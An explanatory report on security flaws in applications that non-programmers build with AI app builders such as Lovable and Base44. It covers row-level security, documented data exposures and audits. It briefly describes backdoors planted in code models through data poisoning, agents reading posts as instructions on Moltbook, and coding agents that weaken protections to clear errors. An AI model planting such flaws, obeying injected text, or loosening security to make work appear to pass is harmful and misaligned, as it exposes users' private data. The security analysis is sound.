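# Vibe coding by non-programmers and the security of applications nobody reviews

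## How people who cannot read code build and publish applications

Vibe coding is building software by describing it in ordinary language to an AI system and accepting the code that comes back with little or no inspection. Since late 2024, a handful of online services have let people publish a working website from such a description without looking at any code. Millions have used these services, including many who cannot read code. Their applications take bookings, keep customer lists and handle payments. Some have also left their databases open to strangers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a public catalog of software faults, records this problem in sites that the Swedish service Lovable generated.

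### The term, and two kinds of people it covers

Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, reproduces the post. Karpathy described talking to a coding tool by voice, accepting every change without reading it, pasting in error messages without comment, and asking for random changes when a bug would not go away. The point was to "forget that the code even exists". He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

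*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces how the term then spread from Karpathy's sense to almost any software development through conversation with an AI, and notes that Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025. The term is now also used for many professionals who let a model write all their code but still read and restructure it. *Vibe Coding* proposes "agentic programming" for this practice but acknowledges that the looser usage has caught on. For security, the narrow sense is the useful one because professionals who read the code are still doing review, meaning that a person able to understand the code checks it before it reaches users.

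Even the narrow sense of vibe coding covers both people who choose not to review the code and people who cannot. Karpathy was in the first group. He remarked that the code had grown beyond his usual comprehension and that he would have to read through it for a while, but he was able to do that and could put it off until his weekend project had customers. A programmer also knows what to ask without reading the code, such as whether the database checks who is requesting data. A non-programmer, meaning a person who publishes an application but cannot read its code, has no such fallback, and being more diligent would not help much.

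*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) defines vibe coding as a practice in which people judge a program by watching what it does, without reading the code line by line. Its formal model represents the human's judgment as a function that takes an output and returns accept or reject, plus feedback. A non-programmer can judge only the output that appears on the screen.

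Being unable to read code also reduces the control a tool gives its user. Jha and colleagues sort coding systems into six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete (level 0) to agents that start maintenance work on their own (level 5). At level 2, the human approves each set of changes, shown as a comparison of old and new code. At level 4, the human approves only a finished outcome, such as a deployed application. A non-programmer who approves a code comparison is in practice working at level 4, even if the tool was designed for level 2.

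### One session, from request to publication

An app builder, such as Lovable, Replit, Bolt or Base44, is a service that writes, hosts and publishes an application from a conversation. For example, a physiotherapist who wants clients to book appointments online might open Lovable and ask for a site where clients can sign in, pick a free slot, and leave a phone number and a few words about their injury.

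The model works within an agent harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and checks while it builds an application. In the architecture that Jha and colleagues describe, the harness first combines the user's request, the earlier conversation and the relevant project files into the text the model will read. The model then plans and writes code. When the model calls for an action, such as installing a package or querying a database, the harness carries it out. The harness then builds the project, returns any error messages to the model, and repeats the cycle.

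The generated application has three parts: a frontend, a backend and a database. The frontend code runs in the visitor's browser, and Lovable reminds its users that the visitor can inspect or change it there. The backend code runs on a server. The database holds the records. In it, the model creates a table, perhaps named `bookings`, with one row per appointment containing the time, the client's user number, the phone number and the note about the injury. According to Real Python's *Lovable*, the built-in backend provides the database and sign-in system using open-source software from Supabase, a database company, though a builder can connect a separate Supabase account instead.

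A preview appears beside the conversation. The physiotherapist books a test appointment, sees it in the calendar, asks for bigger buttons, and publishes the application. Lovable hosts it, and strangers can start using it.

The physiotherapist did not specify who may read the bookings, but would surely say, if asked, that each client should see only their own. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) built their own prototypes and report in *Vibe Coding in Practice* that the requirements AI tools generate often look polished and detailed but tend to omit qualities such as security and performance. The tools then build the application from those requirements.

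### What stands between a visitor and the data

Access control is the set of rules that decide which user may read or change which data. It is "broken" when the rules are missing or wrong. In the older style of web application, the browser talks to a server, and code on that server decides what to fetch from the database. On Supabase the usual arrangement for a browser application is more direct, and Supabase's *Securing your data* sets out how it works. For the booking site, a request goes like this:

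1. The visitor's browser loads the page. Along with it come the database's web address and a public key (Supabase now says "publishable key"; older projects show an "anon key"). Every visitor gets the same key. It lets the browser query the database, and it is safe only if the database's own rules are right.
2. The page sends its query with that key. If the visitor has signed in, it also sends a token that identifies the user.
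3. The database checks its grants, which determine whether signed-out or signed-in visitors may perform this operation on this table at all.
4. The database applies row-level security (RLS), rules that decide, for each row of a table, who may read or change it.

A row-level rule for the booking site, adapted from the examples in Supabase's *Row Level Security*, is short:

```sql
alter table bookings enable row level security;

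create policy "Clients see their own bookings"
on bookings for select
to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = user_id );
```

The expression `auth.uid()` returns the ID of the user making the request. The rule makes the database add a condition to every read of the table, so a query for all bookings returns only the rows with that user's ID. Creating, changing and deleting bookings each require a separate rule.

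Without the first line of that code, anyone whose role holds a grant can read and write the whole table. On existing Supabase projects, the default grants have covered every operation, even for signed-out visitors. Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public* states that anyone with the project's address can then read, change or delete the rows. According to Supabase's *Securing your API*, tables created in the company's dashboard start with row-level security on, but tables created with SQL commands or through another tool need it switched on explicitly. Tables that an AI agent creates with SQL commands therefore start without it.

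Some mistakes a model can make here are easier to notice than others. If it turns row-level security on and writes no rule, the database returns nothing, the calendar stays empty, and the physiotherapist complains. If it leaves row-level security off, or writes a rule whose condition is `true`, the calendar works, and each client sees only their own appointments because the page requests only those. But a stranger who copies the address and key out of the browser can request the rest. Feedback from a non-programmer therefore probably pushes the model toward looser rules, since only rules that are too tight break something on the screen.

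The booking site has a more serious version of this problem. Clients need to see which slots are taken before they book, so part of the data has to be public. But row-level rules apply to whole rows, and the time of an appointment is in the same row as the note about the injury. If a model makes the table public so the calendar can gray out taken slots, it also exposes the notes. A programmer would probably put the taken slots in a separate table. Supabase (2026) acknowledges in a review of its security work that row-level security can be complex for developers who are new to it.

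An application can have barriers besides row-level security. It can send all its queries through backend code and switch off direct access from the browser to the database. Since May 2026, new Lovable projects have started from a template in which a server prepares the pages, though older projects keep the earlier template. Moving access control to the server puts it in code that the model also wrote and the physiotherapist also cannot read. Supabase also issues a secret key that bypasses the row-level rules, so if that key ends up in the frontend, even well-written rules do not protect the data.

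Supabase (2026) explains that when the company launched, a human reviewed each change to a database's structure and turned on row-level security along the way. Now agents and AI platforms create tables too, often with no human looking, so Supabase has been changing the grants to make new tables start closed to the direct route. This default began rolling out to new projects on May 30, 2026, and the date for existing projects was set for October 30. Tables that already existed keep their old grants. The change removes one way of exposing a table by forgetting about it, but it does less for a table the application uses. The agent will get an error message containing the exact command that opens the table, and after it runs that command, keeping strangers out again depends on the row-level rules.

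### The checks that remain

Conventional software passes, at least in principle, five checks before release.

| Check | Conventional release | Non-programmer publishing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A programmer understands the code, having written or read it | Gone |
| Colleague | A second programmer reads each change | Gone |
| Automated scan | A scanner looks for known faults and a programmer judges the findings | Remains, but only software judges the findings |
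| Test | Programmers write tests, including attempts that ought to fail | Partly remains: the agent may run tests, and the publisher clicks through the pages |
| Security team | Specialists examine or attack the application | Gone, unless the publisher buys a substitute |

Plenty of conventional software is published without review by a colleague or a security team, including software written by freelancers who work alone. But these freelancers can still check their own code, which non-programmers who vibe code can never do.

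The automated scan is the most substantial check that remains. Lovable runs a basic scan each time an application is published. It takes 10 to 15 seconds and covers database settings, row-level rules and known patterns of misconfiguration. Among other things, it looks for tables with no row-level rules and rules that give everyone access. A deeper scan is available separately. Lovable tells people building alone that they don't need to know what row-level policies are. Replit blocks known malicious packages at installation, scans installed packages for newly disclosed vulnerabilities, and offers an agent that audits the code before publication. These scans can detect that a table is open, but it is harder to determine whether it should be, because that depends on what the publisher intended. For example, a table of opening hours should be open, but not a table of injuries.

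Testing suffers from the same gap. For every table, Supabase recommends tests that sign in as the owner and then as a stranger, try each operation, and confirm that the stranger fails. A physiotherapist who has built a booking site would not normally run such tests. For work that a security team would otherwise do, Sacra's *Lovable*, a profile by an investment research firm, lists a built-in penetration test, a simulated attack on the finished application, at $100 a time. The test is inexpensive, but publishers have to know that they need it.

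### Accidental and planted flaws

An open `bookings` table would normally be an accidental flaw, a security fault that the model produces without anyone intending it. It could also be a planted flaw, which the model produces because an attacker tampered with its training. The two look the same on the physiotherapist's screen. One way to tamper is data poisoning, which means placing crafted material in a model's training data to change its behavior. An attacker might publish example code that pairs some feature of a request with an insecure way of fulfilling it, and wait for an AI company to collect it. If the attack works, the model may carry a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. If the trigger were the word "clinic", for example, the model would write secure rules for a bakery's site and an open rule for the physiotherapist's.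 Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of triggered attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

### How many people build this way

Most of the available figures are Lovable's own. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites the company's early 2026 report of more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day. By August, Lovable had counted more than 60 million projects since its launch in November 2024. On November 19, Verna (2026), the company's head of growth, wrote in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that users were creating 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and that applications built on the service received over a billion visits a month. These figures don't include applications built on Replit, Bolt and Base44.

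Many projects are surely abandoned soon after they are started and never published. Deng and colleagues gathered 8,695 web applications from public code repositories, all built almost entirely with Lovable or the coding agent Claude Code, and found that 984 of them, or 11.32%, were live on the internet. If the same share of new Lovable projects went live, there would be roughly 136,000 new live applications a week at Lovable's current rate. This estimate is rough because the collection left out very small projects, which probably raises the share, and missed people who never put code in a public repository, likely including most non-programmers.

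Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) says that 80% of builders describe their roles as non-technical. Founders, designers and salespeople are the fastest-growing groups, and nearly two-thirds of builders come from outside the technology industry. The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* points out that nobody has independently audited the 80% figure. A job role is also only a loose proxy for being able to read code, since some designers read it well and some founders used to be engineers. Still, even if a third of the people in non-technical roles could review what they publish, more than half of all builders could not.

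Lovable's users build customer databases, inventory systems, HR platforms and online shops, although *Vibe Coding* advises keeping vibe-coded software for disposable projects that only the creator or a close group will use. Nearly eight in ten of the users Lovable surveyed hope to make money from what they are building, and more than a third of that group already do.

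## Reported incidents: exposed databases and missing access controls

### Lovable and CVE-2025-48757

The best-documented case began on March 20, 2025, with Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Lovable's competitor Replit, was looking at the requests the site's pages sent to its database. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), he altered one request and got back the whole `users` table, including the email addresses of about 500 people.

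Palmer first thought that the key in the page was the fault. But it was only the public key, and the real fault was that the table had no row-level security. On the physiotherapist's booking site, the page might send this request for one client's appointments:

```
GET /rest/v1/bookings?select=time&user_id=eq.41
```

A stranger can copy that request out of the browser, public key included, and send a broader one:

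```
GET /rest/v1/bookings?select=*
```

The asterisk selects every column, and without the filter on the user number, the request covers every row. With no row-level rules to limit the results, the database returns everything, and the stranger doesn't need an account on the site.

Palmer reported the problem on X. By his account, Lovable denied it, then deleted its replies and took Linkable down, and later brought it back with a $2 fee. Meanwhile, he and a colleague, Kody Low, examined Lovable Launched, a showcase of projects made with the service. It had the same fault, so they could download the full list of sites from its database. They wrote a script that opened each site's homepage, recorded the requests it sent to outside services, and resent each one asking for all the data. By March 21 the script had found inadequate rules at 303 endpoints (addresses that answer such requests) on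 170 of the 1,645 sites, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, which are secret strings that let software use a paid service at the owner's expense.

The 10.3% figure could be too low or too high. The script never signed in or went past a homepage, and some of the 1,645 sites presumably had no database to expose, so the share among sites that did have one was probably higher. However, Palmer doesn't describe checking whether each open table was meant to be private. Three of his six example addresses belong to functions, small programs that return something on request, and one of these returns a Google Maps token. Row-level rules don't control who may call a function, so these are a different fault from the one he found on Linkable, if they are faults at all.

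Palmer emailed Lovable on March 21. The company confirmed receipt three days later but, he says, never gave a proper answer. On April 14 an engineer at the data company Palantir, working independently, posted on X about "hacking" several sites that Lovable recommended. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the engineer found personal debts, home addresses and API keys in 47 minutes. Palmer wrote to Lovable again the same day and set a 45-day deadline for going public.

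Lovable released a security scan on April 24. Palmer objected that it only checked whether a table had any row-level rule, so it would pass a table whose rule was wrong. (Lovable's current scan also flags rules that give everyone access.) On May 24 he went back to Linkable, which a Lovable employee maintained. The site now kept its data in a different table, and row-level security seemed to work for anyone testing it while signed in. But when Palmer removed the sign-in token from his request, the database treated him as a signed-out visitor and let him read everything. He could also write to the table, and he got past the checkout by inserting a row for himself with the payment status set to "paid".

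On May 29, 2025, Palmer published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757, which INCIBE rates 9.3 out of 10 for severity. CVE entries usually list the versions of a product that users should stop using. That format suits this flaw poorly because the open tables were in databases attached to customers' applications, and a new version of Lovable would not by itself have restricted access to them.

Lovable's formal objection rests on the same point. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) labels the entry "Disputed" and gives Lovable's reason that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". The objection was added in August 2025, almost three months after the entry was published. In it, Lovable disputes who is responsible for the fault but does not deny that strangers could read the tables.

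This position is hard to reconcile with what Lovable had been telling its customers. In an April thread on X, which Albergotti quotes, the company described sites made with its service as "pretty much guaranteed to be secure" and promised to help keep them so "even if you don't know anything about security". In the same thread, it warned that a badly configured Supabase database can expose data and suggested a human security review for sensitive applications. When the CVE came out, Lovable admitted on X that its security still fell short of its aims and promised to keep improving it.

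The rivalry between the two companies affected the exchange. When Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, criticized Lovable on X, Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, answered that Replit had copied a smaller competitor's security work and was now bashing it. But Palmer had named his employer in his first email, and the Palantir engineer had reached the same finding independently. The rivalry probably matters more for what was left unexamined, since Palmer and Low's statement includes no comparable scan of applications built on Replit.

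In his email to Lovable, Palmer hypothesized that many users don't fully understand row-level security, but he and Low didn't survey the owners of the 170 sites, so nobody knows how many of those owners could read code. Linkable came from inside Lovable, where many people can. Palmer's disclosure says someone was exploiting the flaw, but the evidence it cites is the Palantir engineer's post. According to the vulnerability catalog GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only a proof of concept in June 2025 and judged that attackers could automate the attack. There is no public account of a criminal taking data from any of these sites.

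### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, went viral in late January 2026. Its founder, whom Neowin identifies as Matt Schlicht, chief executive of Octane AI, said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. He said he'd had a vision for the technical architecture and AI had made it real. That fits the narrow sense of vibe coding, but it doesn't make him a non-programmer. Since he talks about technical architecture, he may well be able to read code but not have read Moltbook's.

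Moltbook had the same fault that Palmer had found on Linkable ten months earlier. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a Supabase public key in the page's code. They requested the names and keys of a few agents from the database, which returned them because it had no row-level rules to block the request.

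From there they mapped the rest of the database. When they asked for a table that didn't exist, the error message gave the name of one that did, and a standard feature of the query interface described the others. They found about 4.75 million exposed records, including some 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and 1.5 million tokens that each let its holder take over an agent's account. Some of the conversations contained working credentials for other companies' services, such as OpenAI API keys, so a fault in Moltbook's database could also cost people money on those services.

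Strangers could also write to the database. Wiz tested this by editing a live post. Moltbook's readers were AI agents, which can treat text in a post as an instruction, so anyone who rewrote a popular post could have tried to steer thousands of other people's agents at once.

Moltbook fixed the problem in four rounds over about three hours. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC on January 31. By 23:29 Moltbook had closed three tables, including the one with the agents' keys, and by 00:13 it had closed four more. Wiz then discovered that it could still edit posts, and Moltbook blocked that at 00:44. A few minutes later Wiz found three more open tables, one of which held 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up early for a new product. Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00. This was fast by industry standards, and Wiz considers repeated rounds normal for a young platform. But Wiz kept finding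 what was still open, and if its researchers had stopped after the first fix, everything they found afterward might have stayed open.

Fortune (2026) credits the findings to Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same misconfiguration independently. Wiz mentions no misuse by anyone else. Since Wiz and O'Reilly both found the misconfiguration within days of the site becoming famous, it would be a little surprising if nobody else had.

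### A login check written backwards

Linkable and Moltbook were missing access rules, but in a case from early 2026, a rule did the opposite of what it should. The security researcher Taimur Khan examined an education application that Lovable had featured in its showcase and counted 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* quotes his description of the central one: "The logic says: if you're a logged-in user, deny access."

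In code, such an error can be as small as a missing word. The user ID that `auth.uid()` returns is empty for a signed-out visitor. A developer who wants to admit only signed-in users could write the first of these conditions, and a model that gets it backwards would write the second:

```sql
auth.uid() is not null   -- signed-in users may proceed
auth.uid() is null       -- only strangers may proceed
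```

(This is an illustration, not the application's own code.) Someone who reads code would have a fair chance of catching the mistake, but a scanner that looks for tables without rules would miss it because this table has one.

Khan found that anyone could, without logging in, view every user's data, delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk email and access courses and grade submissions. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports 18,697 exposed records, including 4,538 student accounts. The users included teachers and students at major universities and schools.

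It is odd that nobody noticed, because a check that shuts out signed-in users should produce complaints, as an empty calendar would on the booking site. Perhaps the check guarded operations that ordinary users never perform, such as deleting someone else's account, and the pages they did use worked normally, but this can't be confirmed from TechRadar's account.

It also does not identify the builder, so whether that person could read code is unknown. Khan thought the bug might have slipped through "without proper review", which is a reasonable guess from an outsider. There are no reports that anyone misused the bug. According to The Next Web, Khan had reported it to Lovable, which closed his support ticket. After the story broke, a Lovable spokesperson said that every project gets a free security scan before publication and that developers decide whether to act on its recommendations.

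### Faults in the platform itself

Some failures occur in the app-building platform itself rather than in the code a customer publishes. On July 9, 2025, Wiz found one in Base44, an app builder that the website company Wix had recently bought. Many of Base44's customers were businesses that used it for internal tools, and they could restrict access to employees who signed in through their employer's login system.

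Wiz found a public page documenting Base44's internal interfaces. Two of the listed functions, one for registering a new user and one for confirming the registration with an emailed code, required no authentication. They needed only the application's ID, which Base44 included in every application's web address. Wiz's researchers could therefore register an account for a private application with their own email address, enter the emailed code, and log in. They confirmed that this worked on several companies' applications, which held internal knowledge bases and personnel data.

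The customers who had built these tools could not have prevented the flaw, however well they reviewed their own code, because the faulty functions belonged to Base44. Wiz doesn't suggest that Base44's engineers had vibe coded the login system. The case is still relevant because non-programmers rely on the platform for everything they can't do themselves, so a single fault in it affects all of them. Base44's access settings posed a smaller risk. Two of the three were labeled "private", but one of those still let anyone sign up.

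The shared platform also let Wix fix the flaw for every customer at once, within 24 hours and without any action on their part. By contrast, the 170 sites in Palmer's scan each had their own database, and he complained that Lovable had not notified their owners. At the time of disclosure, Wix said it had found no sign "so far" that anyone had abused the Base44 flaw, and that its investigation was ongoing. Wiz's summary, that Wix had confirmed there was no evidence of past abuse, sounds a little more final.

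In April 2026, Lovable had a fault in its own platform. An X user posting as @weezerOSINT showed that outsiders could open other people's projects and read the source code and the builder's full conversation with the AI. According to Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, the user had read one project's whole chat history and found names, email addresses and dates of birth. *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, puts the number of affected projects in the thousands.

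Lovable first denied that there had been a data breach, then gave a fuller explanation on X, which the technology news site The Stack reproduces. Projects marked "public" had originally exposed their chats as well as their code, as on GitHub, where programmers share code openly. Lovable later realized that many users took "public" to mean only that others could visit the finished application. It began changing the settings in May 2025, and by December chats were private by default. In February 2026, while reorganizing permissions in its backend, the company accidentally reopened the chats of public projects. It fixed this only for new projects. @weezerOSINT tested two projects, and the request was blocked on one from April 2026 but worked on an older one.

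With this fault, what users type matters more than their inability to read code. A programmer who wants a customer table tends to describe its columns, while someone who doesn't know what a column is may well paste in the customer list. Builders also couldn't see that the setting had changed, because nothing in their own applications had changed. None of the coverage identifies anyone who misused the access before @weezerOSINT published it.

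### How cases become known

None of these five cases has a builder known to be unable to read code. A Lovable employee maintained Linkable, Moltbook's founder runs a technology company, the education application's builder is anonymous, and the other two faults were in the platforms themselves. The clearest non-programmer in the reporting is someone Albergotti quotes, who wrote online in March 2025, "Guys, I'm under attack", and added that the fix was taking longer than usual because they were not technical. This is also the only episode in which someone seems to have actually attacked a vibe-coded application. It is the weakest evidence of them all, because the builder's posts describe the symptoms and no researcher published what had failed.

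This is roughly what one should expect, because only someone who can work out what went wrong can write a detailed incident report, and in these cases that person was always an outsider. When the builder can't read code and no outsider takes an interest, the only record of the incident is a worried post, if there is any record.

The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that none occurred. A thief who copies an open table sends the database a request with the same public key that every visitor's browser uses, so detecting the theft requires keeping logs and recognizing an unusual request. Wix could do that for Base44, but probably few owners of the 170 Lovable sites would. The reports establish that strangers could have read real people's addresses, debts and messages, and for Linkable and Moltbook the finders proved that they could also change records. It is unknown how often anyone did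 either with bad intentions.

Commercial interests also influence these reports. Palmer worked for a competitor. Wiz sells cloud security, and its Base44 report explains how customers can use its product to find Base44 applications in their own systems. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access was working for clients to investigate employees' unauthorized use of AI tools when it found about 5,000 exposed applications containing sensitive corporate data. Replit and Lovable objected to how the firm disclosed this. Judging from their posts, @weezerOSINT appears to have nothing to sell, and a commercial motive doesn't make a finding false. The suppliers in these cases mostly disputed responsibility or wording, and Wix confirmed Wiz's finding outright.

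The motive does affect where people look. A security company gets attention for a flaw in a famous application or a popular platform, especially if it can cite a large number, but none for a flaw in a booking site with 40 clients. Finders also prefer faults they can demonstrate without an account, since logging in to someone else's system is legally riskier. Detecting faults that let one customer read another customer's records would require signing in as a customer, so these faults are probably underrepresented.

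Some cases grouped under "vibe coding" don't belong there. Wiz's Moltbook report mentions an earlier data leak at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as a similar oversight, but gives no evidence that vibe coding was involved. Even when an AI wrote the code, a single incident can't show whether a human programmer would have done better. Programmers were leaving databases open long before 2025, and Albergotti notes that even experienced developers get Supabase's access controls wrong.

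Incident reports can't show how common these flaws are, either. These five cases were chosen because someone found a problem, so they are almost no help in judging the more than 60 million projects that Lovable alone has counted. The one figure that resembles a rate has lost accuracy as others repeated it. Khan cited Palmer's scan as 170 applications with "critical flaws", though some of the open endpoints may have been harmless. TechRadar's summary then shortened this to "170 of Lovable's 1,645 apps", which wrongly implies that the March 2025 showcase included every app built with the service.

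More recent reports count affected applications rather than describing single cases. In November 2026, *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that researchers had analyzed 159,041 Lovable applications and found about 4,000 leaking private data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. The same month, *Grok Build*, an article by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, reported that more than 35,000 applications made with the coding tool Grok Build had been accessible without a login.

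## Audits of applications already online

To estimate how common these faults are, researchers have to choose the applications before looking for faults. Deng and colleagues did this most thoroughly, with 200 applications whose code they could read. Several security companies have scanned thousands more from the outside, which reveals much less about each one.

### Two hundred applications, read closely

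Deng and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories (project folders that hold a program's code and its history of changes) for traces left by Lovable or Claude Code. They found 9,041 applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code, and the median time from the first saved change to the last was a little over eight days. The researchers audited 200 of the 984 web applications that were live. These 200 are similar in size to the full collection, with 12% having more than 20,000 lines, compared with about 10% of all 9,041.

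Automated auditors, one of them Claude Code itself, searched the applications' code and produced 11,150 raw reports of possible faults. For each candidate, two researchers read the report, inspected the code and checked the live website. They counted it as a vulnerability only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. Their judgments agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about 11% of the raw reports. Some of the other reports were probably duplicates, since more than one auditor examined the same code, but the drop is still large enough to justify caution about any scan whose raw output nobody has checked.

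The researchers also tested whether their method missed vulnerabilities. Two security researchers who had not helped design it reviewed 20 of the repositories without seeing its reports, and everything they found was already in those reports. When an event happens zero times in *n* trials, 3/*n* is a rough upper limit on its true rate at 95% confidence, so the researchers put the miss rate below 3/20, or 15%. On Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application, the method caught 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities. In the repository review, a vulnerability that both the method and the reviewers overlooked would not count as a miss, so the true number of vulnerabilities could be somewhat higher.

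Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. If the 200 were drawn at random from the live applications, the true share would lie between roughly 86% and 94%, so the sample size isn't a serious weakness. The vulnerable applications had a median of six vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high severity and only 9.36% low.

An application with one minor fault counts toward the 91%, so the figures for particular kinds of fault are more informative. Broken access control affected 64% of the applications, and 268 of the 339 vulnerabilities of this kind (79%) were of critical or high severity. Injection, in which an application treats an outsider's text as code or a command, affected 54%. Authentication failures, in which the check on a user's identity is broken or missing, affected 51.5%.

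More than three quarters of the access control vulnerabilities were in backend code. This suggests that moving access control from the database to a server, which newer app builder templates make easier, shifts the problem without solving it. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because the backend count may include database rules that the agent wrote as code.

Larger applications had more vulnerabilities. The 15 applications with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.13, and the 24 with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.38. The collection left out very small projects, so the physiotherapist's booking site would probably be at the small end of its range or below it. The 91% figure may therefore be too high for the simplest applications people publish, although the small applications had more vulnerabilities per line than the large ones.

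### How the faults got in

Two authors then examined the code, change history and comments around each vulnerability, and wrote down how it seemed to have arisen. They merged their labels into eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code breaks a security rule that the request never mentioned | 55.5% |
| Demo-oriented design | The design includes a stand-in for security that is only good enough for a demonstration | 14.7% |
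| Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place and leaves it out of others that need it | 9.3% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent gets rid of an error by weakening a protection | 8.4% |
| User-dependent security | The application is safe only if the user carries out a further step | 6.1% |
| Forgotten obligations | Code marked as temporary or unfinished goes live | 4.2% |
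| Hallucination | The code relies on a technical feature that doesn't exist | 1.1% |
| Insecure instructions | The instructions themselves ask for something insecure | 0.8% |

One of the paper's examples of a hidden security rule involves an application that writes an outside service's response straight into the page. If the response contains a script, the visitor's browser runs it, so an attacker who can influence the response can act as that visitor. Programmers learn to neutralize such text before displaying it. Hardly any customer would think to ask for this, and the page normally looks the same with or without it.

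In one example of a forgotten obligation, the sign-in code looks up an account by its email address and logs the visitor in without checking a password. A comment in the code was a reminder to add password verification once the table of users had a password field, but nobody did. Anyone who knows a user's email address can get into that user's account. Unusually, a non-programmer could have caught this flaw by typing a wrong password, but people who test a login mostly check whether it lets them in.

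The side effects of function fixes support the earlier suspicion that a non-programmer's complaints push the model toward looser rules. In one application, signing in through Supabase produced an error, so the agent added a second login with a username and password written into the code. The user no longer saw the error, but the application now had a critical vulnerability. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 vulnerabilities to fixes of this kind and rate 77 of them critical or high.

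The causes are less certain than the faults because a repository usually doesn't include the conversation with the AI, so the researchers could rarely see what the user had asked for. They acknowledge that they could identify insecure instructions only when someone had saved them in the repository or a comment referred to them. Some of the vulnerabilities classified under hidden security rules may have come from a request such as "let everyone see the calendar", which would make the 55.5% too high. The two authors' labels agreed well (a kappa of 0.82), but both authors could still have been wrong about a cause. A replay experiment in the same paper, in which agents redo some of the tasks, tests possible causes more directly.

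### Wider scans from the outside

The security company Escape scanned about 5,600 applications. According to Escape's *Methodology*, about 4,000 came from Lovable's own showcase, where Palmer had scanned 1,645 sites. Escape found others through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and through posts in Reddit communities for Lovable and Base44 users. Lovable applications dominate the sample, which includes only 159 from Base44 and 449 from another builder, Create.xyz. Escape left out recognizably educational or medical sites for legal and ethical reasons.

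The scanner read each application's pages and code as a visitor's browser receives them, collected the addresses and keys it found there, and sent harmless requests to see what came back. It found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets, and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. Some reports of the study give the number scanned as 14,600, which is a count of "assets" that includes servers and data services as well as applications.

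Escape does not give the share of applications that had a vulnerability. Its total averages about 0.36 vulnerabilities per application, and a few bad applications could account for many of them. Deng and colleagues' average was 5.93, more than sixteen times Escape's. Most of that gap probably comes from how thoroughly each team searched. Escape ran its scans in a passive mode, checked only a subset of its findings by hand, and calls the results a lower bound. It also reports that most of the vulnerabilities were open to people who hadn't signed in, which is close to inevitable for a scan that worked mainly from outside the login.

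The count of 400 secrets is also uncertain because it may include Supabase public keys, which are supposed to be in the page and are not faults by themselves. Escape rightly marked exposure of Supabase's secret key as critical, but its description also lists "exposed Supabase tokens" among critical weaknesses without always distinguishing the two kinds of key.

Red Access worked on a much larger scale and looked for applications that outsiders could enter without copying a key or altering a request. Lovable, Replit, Base44 and the web hosting company Netlify let customers publish on the companies' own domains. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* reports that the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms. They then looked for applications that opened for anyone with the address, or that admitted anyone who signed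 in with any email address.

The Axios figure given earlier, about 5,000 applications with sensitive corporate data, is more than double what Red Access itself reported three weeks later. In an article for The Hacker News (2026), the company reported more than 380,000 public assets. About 5,000 of these appeared to belong to businesses, and somewhat over 2,000 of those exposed sensitive business or personal information. The lower figure is the better one to use because WIRED also reported close to 2,000.

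About half a percent of the 380,000 is 2,000, but this isn't a failure rate. Most websites are meant to be public, and Red Access singled out the ones that looked corporate, so a private person's exposed customer list could easily have gone uncounted among the other 375,000. Netlify hosted ordinary websites long before vibe coding, so some of the assets may not be AI-built. The search also missed every application that its owner had put on a separate domain.

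Outsiders also can't easily tell whether exposed data is real. WIRED looked at several of the applications and could not confirm that the data was as sensitive or genuine as it appeared. Base44's parent company, Wix, said that two examples seemed to be test sites or to contain AI-generated data. Red Access has partial evidence from the applications' owners. It contacted a few dozen, who confirmed the exposure, and some Base44 users thanked Red Access and fixed the problem. Axios verified that several exposed applications were reachable, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with unredacted customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. Some of the exposures were therefore real, but a few dozen confirmed cases can't establish how many of the 2,000 were.

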